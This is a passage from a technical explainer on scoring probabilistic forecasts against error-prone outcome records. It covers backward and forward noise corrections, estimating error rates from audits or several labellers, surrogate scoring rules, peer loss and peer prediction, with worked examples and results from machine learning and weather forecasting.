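By the losing side's account, the second dispute, over a market on whether the company Strategy would sell bitcoin, is closer to an ordinary recording error. Haberler's *Polymarket'in kararı iki yatırımcıyı mahkemeye taşıdı* (2026) reports that two investors sued Polymarket in July after the market resolved to no. They say that Strategy had disclosed in an official filing that it had sold 32 bitcoins. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026), published a day later, reports an allegation in a lawsuit that Polymarket's process for deciding the truth is open to manipulation.

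If the investors are right, the market paid people who were wrong about the sale and took money from people who were right. The people who were wrong would also have scored better under the Brier loss. After the "no" ruling, a forecaster who gave the sale a probability of 0.95 would have a loss of 0.9025, and one who gave it 0.05 would have a loss of 0.0025. A "yes" ruling would have swapped the two losses.

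## How can a score be corrected when the error rates are known?

An evaluator who knows how often the labels are wrong can make honest reports optimal again in two ways. Backward correction changes the score so that the label errors cancel out on average. Forward correction converts the report into the probability of a yes label if the report were right, then applies the ordinary score. Both methods use the error rates a and b and assume random errors. Liu and Guo (2020), in *Peer Loss Functions*, describe the need to know those rates as the bottleneck in applying such methods.

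### Backward correction

For a given report r, let A be the loss for a yes label and B the loss for a no label. The aim is to choose A and B so that, whatever the truth, the average loss over the label errors equals the loss with a perfect record. This gives one equation for each truth:

(1 − b)A + bB = S(r, 1)

aA + (1 − a)B = S(r, 0).

As long as J is not zero, these two equations have exactly one solution:

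A = [(1 − a)S(r, 1) − b S(r, 0)]/J

B = [(1 − b)S(r, 0) − a S(r, 1)]/J.

Natarajan and colleagues published this correction in 2013 for training classifiers on error-prone labels. The table applies it to the Brier loss for a report of 0.9, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2 as before.

| | Yes label | No label | Average if the truth is yes | Average if the truth is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Brier loss | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.170 | 0.730 |
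| Corrected Brier loss | −0.219 | 0.924 | 0.010 | 0.810 |

Whether or not the event happens, the corrected loss averages to what the report would have lost with a perfect record. The same is therefore true whatever the event's probability, so the corrected loss is strictly proper for the event itself. In the earlier comparison of forecasters, Dan's expected loss returns to 0.090 and Eve's to 0.130, so Dan wins again. Forecasters need to know about the correction, because someone who believes the probability is 0.9 but still reports 0.73 to allow for the errors now loses an extra 0.029 on average.

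A negative loss looks odd, because it is better than a perfect forecast can earn under the ordinary Brier loss. Rewriting the formula for A shows where it comes from:

A = S(r, 1) + (b/J)[S(r, 1) − S(r, 0)].

The adjustment to a yes label depends on b, the rate at which the evaluator misses real events, and isn't a guess about whether that particular yes is false. Out of five true events, the evaluator on average records four correctly and misses one. A forecaster who said 0.9 gets a loss of 0.924 for the miss and −0.219 for each of the four correct labels, which averages to 0.01.

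*Surrogate Scoring Rules* reaches the same kind of correction while studying how to pay forecasters. Its definition is looser, requiring only that the average corrected score be an increasing function of the expected score against the truth. For example, a designer who knows that J is positive can skip dividing by J, which shrinks every expected score by the same factor and doesn't change the best report. *Replication Markets* (2020), a project that collects forecasters' confidence in scientific claims, tests this approach because the truth about such claims is usually unavailable when the forecasters must be scored.

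With more than two outcomes, the evaluator lists the losses for a report, one for each possible truth, as a vector s. The corrected losses, one for each possible label, are

T⁻¹s,

where T is the noise matrix. Averaging over the label errors multiplies this vector by T, which gives back s. Patrini and colleagues introduced this form for neural networks and gave the two corrections their names.

For the weather station that records 30% of snowy days as rain, the formula leaves the loss for a rain label unchanged, even though only rain labels can be wrong. It changes the loss for a snow label to (S_snow − 0.3 S_rain)/0.7, which compensates forecasters for the snowy days that the station records as rain.

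### Forward correction

In forward correction, the evaluator converts the report r into a + Jr and scores that number against the label with an ordinary strictly proper rule. The probability of a yes label is a + Jp, so the expected loss is lowest when a + Jr = a + Jp, which means r = p. With several outcomes, the evaluator replaces the report vector r with Tᵀr.

A report of 0.9 converts to 0.73, so the Brier loss is 0.073 if the label is yes and 0.533 if it is no. If the true probability is 0.9, the average loss is 0.197, whereas scoring the original report against the true outcomes would give an average of 0.090. Forward correction gives forecasters the right incentive, but it does not estimate the score they would have received if every label were correct.

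Under the Brier loss, the forward and backward corrections rank forecasters in the same order on any set of labels, provided that the error rates are the same throughout the set. Expanding the squares shows that the forward-corrected loss equals J² times the backward-corrected loss, plus an amount that depends only on the label and is therefore the same for every forecaster.

They can disagree under the logarithmic loss. The table gives expected losses for an event with a true probability of 0.9. Backward correction reproduces the middle column.

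| Report | Logarithmic loss against the truth | Forward-corrected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.583 |
| 0.7 | 0.441 | 0.626 |
| 0.999 | 0.692 | 0.597 |

The honest report ranks first in both columns, but the other two swap ranks. Scored against the truth, 0.999 gets a large loss because the event fails to happen one time in ten. Forward correction converts 0.999 into about 0.8, which is close to 0.73, the frequency of yes labels. A developer who wants a model to learn p can use either correction, but someone who wants to rank imperfect forecasters by their logarithmic loss against the truth needs the backward correction.

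### What happens as J approaches zero

Under any scoring rule, backward correction divides the gap between the yes score and the no score by J. The average is right, but individual scores swing more widely, so an evaluator needs more events to tell two forecasters apart. When both forecasters make the same pair of reports throughout, the number of events needed grows by a factor of

q(1 − q)/[J²p(1 − p)].

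For Dan and Eve, the factor is about 4.5. If every outcome is recorded correctly, Dan's expected lead reaches two standard errors after 36 events; with corrected scores, it takes about 160. The next table shows how quickly the factor grows when the two error rates are equal and p is 0.9.

| Each error rate | J | Range of corrected Brier losses | Events needed, compared with a perfect record |
|---|---|---|---|
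| 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.125 to 1.125 | 2.6 times |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.33 to 1.33 | 5.9 times |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.75 to 1.75 | 16 times |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −2 to 3 | 68 times |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | −4.5 to 5.5 | 276 times |

Forward-corrected Brier losses always stay between 0 and 1, but this doesn't reduce the number of events needed, because neither correction can recover information that the labels have lost. As J shrinks, a + Jr covers a narrower interval, so different reports earn almost the same score. At J = 0.1, the expected penalty for a wrong report is a hundredth of its usual size.

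The logarithmic loss has a further problem under backward correction. For a yes label, the corrected loss is

−log r − (b/J) log(r/(1 − r)).

The second term falls without limit as r approaches 1. A report of 0.999 gets −1.97 for a yes label and 7.89 for a no label, and more extreme reports get more extreme scores. A large network that memorises its training labels can therefore push its training loss towards minus infinity. Natarajan and colleagues state their result for bounded losses, and an evaluator can bound the loss by restricting reports to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999. Under forward correction, the logarithmic loss can't exceed −log a (2.30 here) for a yes label or −log b (1.61 here) for a no label.

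Natarajan and colleagues also bound the gap between a classifier trained on the corrected loss and the best classifier of the same type. Part of that bound is proportional to 1/J, so it grows as J shrinks. They find that backward correction keeps the squared and logistic losses convex, so when a simple model is trained, any local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. The hinge loss, which is common for classifiers that output decisions instead of probabilities, can become non-convex after correction.

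### How the two corrections perform in training

Patrini and colleagues compared the corrections on neural networks after changing training labels in only some categories, for instance labelling some trucks as cars and swapping some cats with dogs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on test data without added errors when the corrections used the true noise matrix. The error rate is the chance of a wrong label in the affected categories. For the film reviews, it applies to one of the two classes, and the rate for the other was 5%.

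| Training data | Error rate | No correction | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 32-layer network | 20% | 89.0 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 32-layer network | 60% | 53.6 | 74.3 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 60% | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 |
| Film reviews, word-embedding network | 40% | 58.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

Both corrections help a lot when errors are common. Forward correction nearly matches the accuracy of training without added errors, which was 90.1% on CIFAR-10 and 68.5% on CIFAR-100. At the 60% error rate, images of cats and dogs were more likely to have each other's label than their own, so J was negative for that pair. Forward correction could still use those labels because the matrix contained the rates at which they were swapped.

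Backward correction did worse than no correction on CIFAR-10 at the lower error rate. Patrini and colleagues argue that the cause isn't statistical, since both corrections lead to the right answer with unlimited data. They suspect either numerical trouble from inverting the matrix or a change in the shape of the loss that makes training harder. The unlimited reward for memorising labels may also contribute. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing T with the identity matrix, which represents a perfect record, before inverting it. This reduces extreme values, but the corrected score is no longer exactly right on average. They ran each photograph experiment only once and measured the accuracy of decisions, so these results don't show how good the networks' probabilities were.

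The gains were much smaller on real errors. Clothing1M contains a million pictures of clothes with unreliable labels, and Patrini and colleagues estimated its noise matrix from 50,000 pictures that also had checked labels. Accuracy was 68.9% without correction, 69.1% with backward correction and 69.8% with forward correction. One plausible reason is that confusing pictures are more likely to be mislabeled than clear ones, which a single noise matrix can't represent. Training the forward-corrected network further on the checked labels raised its accuracy to 80.4%, compared with 75.2% for a network trained on the checked labels alone.

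### Error-corrected scores in meteorology

Ferro arrived at the same requirement for weather forecasts. A corrected score, averaged over the observation errors, should equal the score against the truth. For yes-or-no events, this gives the two equations above. They have only one solution, so Ferro's corrected Brier score is the backward-corrected Brier loss.

The correction addresses both problems that Ferro raised. It restores the right ranking and makes scores comparable when the quality of the observations changes. For the forecaster whose ordinary Brier loss stayed at 0.18 for two years despite better reports, the corrected loss falls to 0.09, as it would if outcomes were recorded without error. Forward correction would give about 0.17 in the second year and hide most of the improvement.

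For temperatures and other quantities, suppose a reading y equals the true value x plus an independent random error with mean zero and variance ω². If a normal forecast has mean μ and variance v, the squared distance (y − μ)² is on average ω² larger than (x − μ)². Subtracting ω² gives the corrected logarithmic loss:

½ log v + [(y − μ)² − ω²]/(2v) + ½ log 2π.

In the thermometer example, this loss is lowest on average at the true variance of 4, not at the readings' variance of 5. To use the formula, we need to know the size of the thermometer's errors but not how true temperatures vary. As with yes-or-no events, the correction makes scores more variable. For example, if a forecast has a variance of 0.1 and the reading equals its mean, the correction lowers the loss by 5.

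### A steadier score that needs more information

Naveau and Bessac proposed a different correction that varies less. It averages the ordinary score over the values the truth might have taken, given the observation. The corrected score is E[S(f, X) | Y = y], where S is the ordinary score, f is the forecast, X is the truth and Y is the observation.

Suppose the true temperatures in the thermometer example have a long-run mean of 10 degrees. After a reading of 15 degrees, the best estimate of the true temperature is 14, with a remaining variance of 0.8. Naveau and Bessac's score averages the ordinary loss over a normal distribution with mean 14 and variance 0.8.

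Naveau and Bessac prove that their score never has a higher variance than Ferro's. Their score is the average of the score against the truth, given the observation, and the score against the truth is the average of Ferro's score, given the truth. Averaging over unknowns can only reduce variance. For a forecast with the correct mean in the thermometer example, Ferro's score has 1.56 times the variance of the score against the truth, and Naveau and Bessac's has 0.64 times that variance.

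To calculate what the truth might have been, however, the evaluator needs the distribution of the truth before seeing the observation, and a forecast is supposed to supply exactly that. The long-run climate is an obvious substitute, but it can create a new bias. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and the error rates are again 0.1 and 0.2. An evaluator who starts from 30% will conclude that a day with a yes label was wet with probability 0.77, and that a day with a no label was wet with probability 0.09. Now take days on which a well-informed forecaster knows that the chance of rain is 90%. The evaluator records rain on 73% of them, so the average weight on "wet" is

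0.73 × 0.77 + 0.27 × 0.09 ≈ 0.59.

The best report is therefore 59%, which is even further from the truth than the 73% that scores best without the correction. Starting from 90% on those days would make the honest report best, but an evaluator who could do that would already know the forecast. Naveau and Bessac's equality of averages is correct for a fixed forecast and a known distribution of the truth. But when forecasters know more about a particular day than the evaluator's distribution contains, the report that scores best after correction can differ from the honest one.

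Bessac and Naveau later applied the method to 744 hourly wind speeds from a station in Wisconsin, taking the distribution of true speeds from a statistical model fitted earlier. Their benchmark for the average logarithmic loss against the truth was 1.76. Scoring against the raw measurements gave 1.97, with a standard deviation of 1.52 across hours, and their correction gave 1.81, with a standard deviation of 1.15. The correction removed most of the bias and some of the variation. The benchmark and the correction both depend on the fitted model, so the example doesn't show what happens when the model is wrong.

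### Do AI weather models still lead after correction?

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that changing the record forecasts are scored against can reverse the order of two real forecasting systems. The earlier evidence from seasonal forecasts had left this open. They compared two AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs many simulations to estimate probabilities, using forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022.

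Wessel and colleagues used two reference datasets: HRES-fc0, the starting conditions for the European Centre's high-resolution forecasts, and ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on a coarser grid. HRES-fc0 contains 795,818 cases of record heat in 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. If ERA5 is correct, HRES-fc0 misses about half of the true cases.

When 72-hour forecasts were scored against HRES-fc0, WeatherNext2's Brier loss for record heat was 24% lower than the physics-based ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble beat both. Most of the AI models' deficit against ERA5 came from records that appear only in HRES-fc0. The AI models gave those cases higher probabilities, which count as successes against HRES-fc0 and false alarms against ERA5.

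Wessel and colleagues then corrected the Brier scores twice, first scoring against HRES-fc0 while treating ERA5 as the truth, and then the other way round. Ferro's simple formula requires the label errors to be unrelated to the forecast once the truth is known. That is unlikely here, because the labels come from applying thresholds to a continuous temperature. Wessel and colleagues therefore used a version that lets a and b depend on the forecast probability, which they divided into ten bands. This version comes from *Uncertainties in the observational reference* (Ramon, Lledó and colleagues, 2023), a study of seasonal wind forecasts.

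This version gives an unbiased estimate of the Brier loss against the assumed truth, but Wessel and colleagues note that it is no longer proper. Changing a report may also change the error rates in the formula, so a forecaster could gain by moving to a more favourable band. An evaluator can still use this version to compare finished forecasts, but it would be a poor basis for paying forecasters or training models.

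After correction, the AI models beat the physics-based ensemble whichever dataset served as the truth. Wessel and colleagues treat the corrected scores as only diagnostic where J is below 0.05. At those values, the formula multiplies the adjustment by more than 20.

Even so, the result that treats ERA5 as the truth is doubtful. An exact correction should reproduce the ordinary scores against ERA5, which favour the physics-based ensemble at the highest thresholds. The corrected scores favour the AI models instead, so the estimated error rates probably don't capture the whole disagreement between the datasets. One possible cause is that Wessel and colleagues pooled lead times when estimating the rates, even though the ranking against ERA5 differs between 72 and 84 hours.

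Weather stations provide better evidence for the AI models' lead. Neither model trained directly on the station data, although both reference datasets draw on it. Across 5,778 stations, WeatherNext2's Brier loss for record heat was 10% lower than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% lower at 84 hours. WeatherGen's was 7% lower at 72 hours and 16% lower at 84 hours.

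## What can be done when the error rates are unknown?

Both corrections need values for a and b. If an evaluator assumes the wrong values, a′ and b′, the best report under either correction is

(q − a′)/(1 − a′ − b′).

Someone who trusted the assumed rates would calculate this probability from q. If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the best report is 0 or 1, respectively. The table shows some best reports when the true rates are 0.1 and 0.2.

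| Assumed a′ and b′ | Belief 0.05 | Belief 0.5 | Belief 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (no correction) | 0.135 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.094 | 0.444 | 0.756 |
| 0.15 and 0.15 | 0 | 0.429 | 0.829 |
| 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.058 | 0.583 | 1 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 (correct) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Compared with no correction, assuming 0.05 for both rates barely improves the best report for a belief of 0.9 and slightly worsens it for a belief of 0.5. Assuming 0.15 for both gives the right J, but a forecaster with a belief of 0.05 should then report zero. Overestimating the errors can be worse than underestimating them. With b′ = 0.3, a forecaster with a belief of 0.9 should report 1, and under the backward-corrected logarithmic loss their expected loss falls without limit as the report approaches 1.

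Hanada and Futami derive the size of the mistake. The best report minus the honest one is

[(1 − p)(a − a′) − p(b − b′)]/(1 − a′ − b′).

Misjudging b is all that matters for events that are almost certain to happen, and misjudging a is all that matters for very unlikely ones. The estimate of a must be especially accurate when events are rare. For example, if the true value of a is 0.05 but the evaluator assumes 0.04, and b is correctly set at 0.2, the best report for a 1% risk is about 2.3%.

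### Estimating the rates from an audit

The simplest way to estimate the error rates is to audit a sample of cases with a slower, more reliable method. The share of truly negative cases that the evaluator labeled yes estimates a, and the share of truly positive cases that it labeled no estimates b.

Small audits leave the error rates quite uncertain. Suppose an audit covers 100 of the evaluator's cases, of which 30 are truly positive, and the true error rates are again a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. The standard error is 3.6 percentage points for a and 7.3 points for b. After correction with these estimates, the best report for a belief of 0.9 will typically be off by about 9 points. Reducing that to 2 points would take about 2,200 audited cases.

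The expert check of 100 automatic question resolutions, described earlier, found too few errors to estimate a and b separately. Even if the two rates are equal, the 95% interval for the error rate means that an event with a probability of 0.99 could be labeled yes anywhere from 89% to 97% of the time.

Audits are hardest when one outcome is rare. If 1% of cases are truly positive, a random audit of 100 cases will contain about one positive, which is far too few to estimate b reliably. The evaluator can find more positives by auditing extra cases with yes labels, but must then reweight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

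Without an audit, one label per case is not enough to determine the error rates. A yes frequency of 73% could come from events with a probability of 0.9 and the error rates above, or from events with a probability of 0.73 and an evaluator that makes no mistakes. An extra assumption can make it possible to determine the error rates. For example, if an engineer knows which cases are certain to be positive and which are certain to be negative, the yes frequencies in those two groups are 1 − b and a.

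Some engineers instead add a layer to a neural network to represent the noise matrix, train it with the rest of the network, and remove it before using the model. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) warns that the resulting estimates generally have large errors when the only training data are error-prone labels or when errors are common. The paper also cites reports that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are wrong, which is too wide a range to provide a useful default error rate.

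### Estimating the rates from several labellers

If several people or programs label the same cases, their agreements and disagreements contain information about their error rates. The usual method assumes that their errors are independent given the truth, meaning that among cases with the same true label, one labeller is no more likely to be wrong when another is wrong.

Comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent frequencies the evaluator can observe shows how many labellers are needed. Each labeller has two unknown error rates, and the base rate, the share of cases that are truly positive, is also unknown, so K labellers give 2K + 1 unknowns. They can produce 2^K patterns of answers, and because the frequencies of these patterns add up to one, only 2^K − 1 of them are independent.

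| Labellers | Independent frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

Two labellers therefore can't determine the rates without further information. Hanada and Futami show that three labellers can, up to swapping yes and no, if each labeller's J is not zero. Having as many equations as unknowns would not by itself guarantee a unique solution. With more than two outcomes, three labellers can still be enough if each one's noise matrix has an inverse, according to the review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024).

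The calculation is easiest when all three labellers have the same rates. Let m be the base rate, and let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be how often one given labeller, two given labellers and all three say yes. Then

f₁ = (1 − m)a + m(1 − b)

f₂ = (1 − m)a² + m(1 − b)²

f₃ = (1 − m)a³ + m(1 − b)³.

*Surrogate Scoring Rules* gives the solution. The numbers a and 1 − b are the two roots of x² − sx + k = 0, where

s = (f₃ − f₁f₂)/(f₂ − f₁²) and k = (f₁f₃ − f₂²)/(f₂ − f₁²).

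For example, if the evaluator observes f₁ = 0.31, f₂ = 0.199 and f₃ = 0.1543, then s = 0.9 and k = 0.08, so the roots are 0.1 and 0.8. Either a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and 30% of cases are truly positive, or a = 0.8, b = 0.9 and 70% are truly positive. Both solutions fit the data perfectly because the evaluator can't see which group of cases is truly positive. To choose between them, the evaluator needs one more fact, such as that the labellers are better than chance or that most cases are negative.

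When labellers have different error rates, engineers often use Dawid and Skene's 1979 model to estimate all the unknowns together. The usual algorithm alternates between estimating the truth of each case from the current rates and updating the rates from those estimates. It can stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

Two labellers can be enough if the evaluator can divide the cases into two groups with different base rates but the same error rates. Each group provides three frequencies, so there are six frequencies from which to estimate six unknowns. Hanada and Futami separate the cases to which a model gives low probabilities from those to which it gives high ones. The model doesn't have to be calibrated, but the estimates become unstable if the two base rates are close.

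In their recalibration tests with simulated errors, described earlier, each case had two to four labellers whose errors were independent by design. With estimated error rates, two of the three recalibration methods reduced the average error in the models' probabilities on all four datasets. On a dataset of medical spending, for instance, the best method cut it from 10.7 to 2.4 percentage points. The third method, which has only one adjustable number, was too rigid to benefit much from knowing the error rates, and it raised the average error to 12.1 points on the same dataset.

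A majority vote is a simpler way to use several labels, but it doesn't remove all the errors. With three independent labellers, it lowers a from 0.1 to 0.028 and b from 0.2 to 0.104, which raises the best report for a belief of 0.9 from 0.73 to 0.81.

### When labellers make the same mistakes

These estimates are based on agreement, so labellers who make the same mistakes appear more accurate than they are. In the extreme case, three copies of the same program always agree. If each outputs yes 31% of the time, then f₁, f₂ and f₃ are all 0.31, and the equations give error rates of zero, however often the program is wrong.

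Partial copying has the same effect, but milder. Suppose the three labellers in the worked example all give one labeller's answer in a random half of the cases and answer independently in the rest. The estimated rates fall to about 0.05 and 0.08, although the true rates are still 0.1 and 0.2. After correction with these estimates, the best report for a belief of 0.9 is only 0.78.

Labellers can make the same mistakes without copying each other, because a blurred photograph or an ambiguous question can mislead all of them. With three labellers, there are only as many frequencies as unknowns, so the evaluator can't test for this. With four, there are six more frequencies than unknowns, so a poor fit can reveal that the errors aren't independent. Labellers who all give identical answers would still pass this test, because such answers fit the model perfectly.

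Independence between labellers' mistakes matters only for estimating the error rates. If an evaluator learns the rates a and b from an audit, the correction works for each labeller even when several of them make the same mistakes.

Hanada and Futami also tried their method on the human labels in CIFAR-10N, where they couldn't assume that errors were independent. Recalibrating with estimated rates moved the model closer to the dataset's original labels and widened its gap to the averaged human answers from 2.8 to 4.3 points, the opposite of the effect of the uncorrected recalibration described earlier. The estimated rates were therefore good enough to improve calibration against the original labels, even though the assumptions behind them may not have held.

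### Surrogate scoring rules

Forecasters can also serve as each other's labellers. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, Yang Liu, Juntao Wang and Yiling Chen use this idea to score forecasts when nobody has recorded the outcomes.

Suppose Gina is one of many people forecasting a large set of yes-or-no questions, and at least three people answer each question. To score one of her reports, the evaluator picks another forecaster at random and turns that person's probability into a yes or no by a random draw, so a report of 0.7 becomes a yes 70% of the time. This reference answer replaces the recorded outcome.

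The evaluator then estimates the reference's error rates. Across all the questions, it counts how often the answers drawn from one, two and three forecasters other than Gina are all yes, and solves the three equations above. Gina's reports don't affect the estimated rates. The evaluator then uses the backward correction to score Gina's report against the reference.

To choose between the two solutions, the evaluator has to know whether the true answer is yes for more or fewer than half of the questions. If everyone always answers yes, the evaluator can tell from the equations that the reference carries no information, and pays nothing.

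If there are enough questions and forecasters, and each person applies the same strategy to every question, honest reporting gives Gina the best expected score whatever strategies the others use. Honesty is strictly best if the others' average report carries some information about the truth. Her expected score is then the same as under the ordinary rule with an error-free record of the outcomes. With limited data, the estimated error rates are slightly off, but honesty is still optimal in a large enough sample if forecasters must round their reports, for example to whole percentages.

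The guarantee requires demanding conditions. The questions must be similar enough for each forecaster to be equally reliable on all of them, forecasters' information must be independent given the truth, and each forecaster must use one strategy throughout. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018), an earlier version of the work, proves that the last condition can't simply be dropped. Suppose two people have seen opposite evidence, but everyone else's reports are the same in both cases. An evaluator who sees only reports must give the same score to the same answer from either person, so it can't make yes strictly better for one and no strictly better for the other.

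Questions with more outcomes need more data. With three outcomes, there are already eight unknowns, and six solutions fit equally well. Outcomes may also not correspond across questions, so a single noise matrix for all questions may make little sense.

Liu, Wang and Chen tested the method on 14 datasets of human judgements. Seven came from forecasting competitions, mainly about world events, and seven from studies with questions on topics such as state capitals and art prices. They compared each person's surrogate score with the score based on the true answers. The correlation was above 0.8 in nine of the 14 datasets under all three scoring rules they tried, which was better than four other methods that don't use the true answers.

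The surrogate losses were too low by around 20%. Liu, Wang and Chen fitted a line to the average scores of groups of forecasters and found that for each one-point increase in the true loss, the surrogate loss rose by 0.74 points under the Brier rule and 0.73 under the logarithmic rule. A fixed scaling factor could correct this without changing anyone's incentives. But the competition tests used each person's last forecast before a question closed, when majority votes were right on 86% to 96% of questions, so the results are weaker evidence about harder, long-range forecasts.

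Liu and Chen's earlier paper compares estimated and true error rates on the seven non-competition datasets. The table gives four of them.

| Questions | True a | Estimated a | True b | Estimated b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals, first study | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| General knowledge | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Skin lesions | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Art prices, first study | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

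None of the 14 estimates across the seven datasets is higher than the true rate. Shared mistakes would produce this pattern, and people plausibly do share misconceptions about general knowledge and skin lesions. For general knowledge, the true J is 0.06, but the estimates imply 0.34. If the reference's errors were otherwise random, someone who believed 0.9 would get the best expected score by reporting about 0.57. Even so, the estimated Brier scores were close to the true ones, with an average squared difference between 0.002 and 0.02. The method therefore seems more reliable for finding good forecasters than for guaranteeing that honest reports score best. The *Replication Markets* organisers planned to use it partly to identify good forecasters, giving those with better surrogate scores more weight in the combined forecast.

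### Peer loss

An engineer training a classifier can avoid estimating the rates altogether. Liu and Guo take the ordinary loss on a case and subtract the loss from a deliberate mismatch, which pairs the model's report on one random case with the label of another. For case n, with other random cases i and j, the peer loss is

S(rₙ, yₙ) − S(rᵢ, yⱼ).

The score on the mismatched pair shows how well the model would do by predicting common labels without telling cases apart. Subtracting that score removes the reward for doing so.

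To see why the error rates drop out, let D(r) = S(r, 1) − S(r, 0), the extra loss that a report r receives if the label is yes. The expected ordinary loss on a case is S(r, 0) + qD(r). In the mismatched pair, the label comes from an unrelated case, so the chance of a yes is the overall yes frequency, a + Jm. The terms in S(r, 0) cancel on average, and since q = a + Jp, the expected peer loss is

J × the average over cases of (p − m)D(r).

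With a perfect record, the formula is the same except that J = 1. Random errors therefore multiply every model's expected peer loss by J, which is Liu and Guo's noise-invariance lemma. As long as J is positive, the same model has the lowest expected peer loss with or without the errors, and the engineer needs to know nothing else about them.

The same formula shows that peer loss doesn't reward honest probabilities. If p is greater than m, the best report minimizes D(r). For the Brier loss, D(r) = 1 − 2r, which is smallest at r = 1. For the logarithmic loss, D(r) = log((1 − r)/r), which falls without limit as r approaches 1. If p is less than m, the best report is 0 for both losses. For a disease with a base rate of 10%, the best report is 1 for a patient whose risk is 15% and 0 for one whose risk is 9%.

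Peer loss therefore sorts cases by whether their probability of being positive is above or below the base rate, m. When half the cases are truly positive, this is the same as picking the more likely outcome, and Liu and Guo prove that peer loss then leads to the most accurate classifier of the chosen type. When m is not one half, they prove only that the loss of accuracy is at most |2m − 1|. With a base rate of 30%, that allows a loss of up to 40 percentage points.

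Balancing the data is hard because the engineer sees only the labels. Suppose 30% of cases are truly positive, and the evaluator mislabels 10% of negatives and 20% of positives. In a sample with equal numbers of yes and no labels, only about 43% of cases are truly positive.

Liu and Guo also propose multiplying the mismatched term by a weight. The right weight restores the most accurate classifier for any base rate, but it depends on the base rate and the error rates, so the engineer has to know them or find a good weight by trial and error. In the example with a 30% base rate, the weight is about 0.26. The best report for a belief of 0.9 is then 0.88, which is much closer to the honest report of 0.9 than 1 is.

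Liu and Guo compared peer loss with backward correction that used the true error rates. They report results for six standard datasets with simulated errors, at three combinations of error rates. Peer loss gave the more accurate classifier in 15 of the 18 comparisons with balanced classes, and in 13 of 18 when they left the classes as they were and tuned the weight on error-prone labels. The table shows some of the balanced results as percentages of correct answers on test data without added errors.

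| Dataset | a and b | No correction | Backward correction | Peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 0.4 and 0.4 | 62.6 | 75.4 | 81.9 |
| Credit applicants | 0.1 and 0.3 | 51.9 | 56.3 | 63.9 |
| Simulated waveforms | 0.2 and 0.4 | 81.0 | 89.0 | 88.1 |
| Image segments | 0.2 and 0.4 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 83.6 |

The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10 photographs. With 40% of the labels wrong, peer loss raised accuracy from 82.1% to 83.8%.

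These tests measure decisions, which peer loss is suited to. Liu and Guo also show that peer loss keeps the boundary between two classes sharp when wrong labels blur the boundary learned by ordinary training. In their example, one class forms a ring around the other, so every true probability is 0 or 1 and sharp reports are correct, but a sharp report would be badly wrong for a patient with a 15% risk.

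## Can reports be scored with no record of the truth?

Sometimes an evaluator has no outcome to score a report against. A diner's opinion of a restaurant can't be checked against a correct answer, and the outcome of a long-range forecast may arrive too late to motivate the forecaster. The evaluator can still pay people by comparing their reports with each other, which economists call peer prediction. Surrogate scoring rules first estimate how often the other reports are wrong, but most methods don't.

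The name comes from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), a working paper that became a journal article in 2005. It deals with people who rate products. Each rater reports an impression, such as "high" or "low" quality, rather than a probability. The organiser converts the report into a forecast of what another rater will say, then grades that forecast against the other rater's report with a strictly proper scoring rule.

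### Turning a report into a forecast

Suppose half of all restaurants are good and half are bad. Each diner gets an impression that is right 80% of the time, and diners make their mistakes independently. Hugo's impression is "high". Iris, who ate at the same restaurant, has the same impression if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The organiser therefore converts a report of "high" into a 68% forecast that Iris will say "high", and a report of "low" into a 32% forecast. Hugo's payment is the logarithm of the probability that his forecast gave to Iris's actual report. If Iris is honest, Hugo's expected payments are

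honest report: 0.68 log 0.68 + 0.32 log 0.32 ≈ −0.627

false report: 0.68 log 0.32 + 0.32 log 0.68 ≈ −0.898.

The payments are negative, but the organiser can add a constant without changing anyone's best report.

Paying people to agree would also make honesty optimal in this example, but it stops working when one impression is much more common. Miller and colleagues give an example in which 85% of people have a good experience with a good product and 45% have one with a bad product. Someone who had a bad experience still believes there is a 54% chance that another rater had a good one, so a reward for agreement would favour a false report. Peer prediction removes this incentive by treating a report of "bad" as a 54% forecast of "good", which matches the rater's belief, and a report of "good" as a 71% forecast. An honest report then scores −0.69 on average, and a false one scores −0.75.

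The organiser can also make the payments large enough to reward effort. If Hugo reports on a restaurant without eating there, his expected payment is −0.763, which is 0.136 less than an honest diner's. If a visit costs him the equivalent of $1, multiplying all payments by $7.40 is just enough to make the visit worthwhile.

### When everyone says "high"

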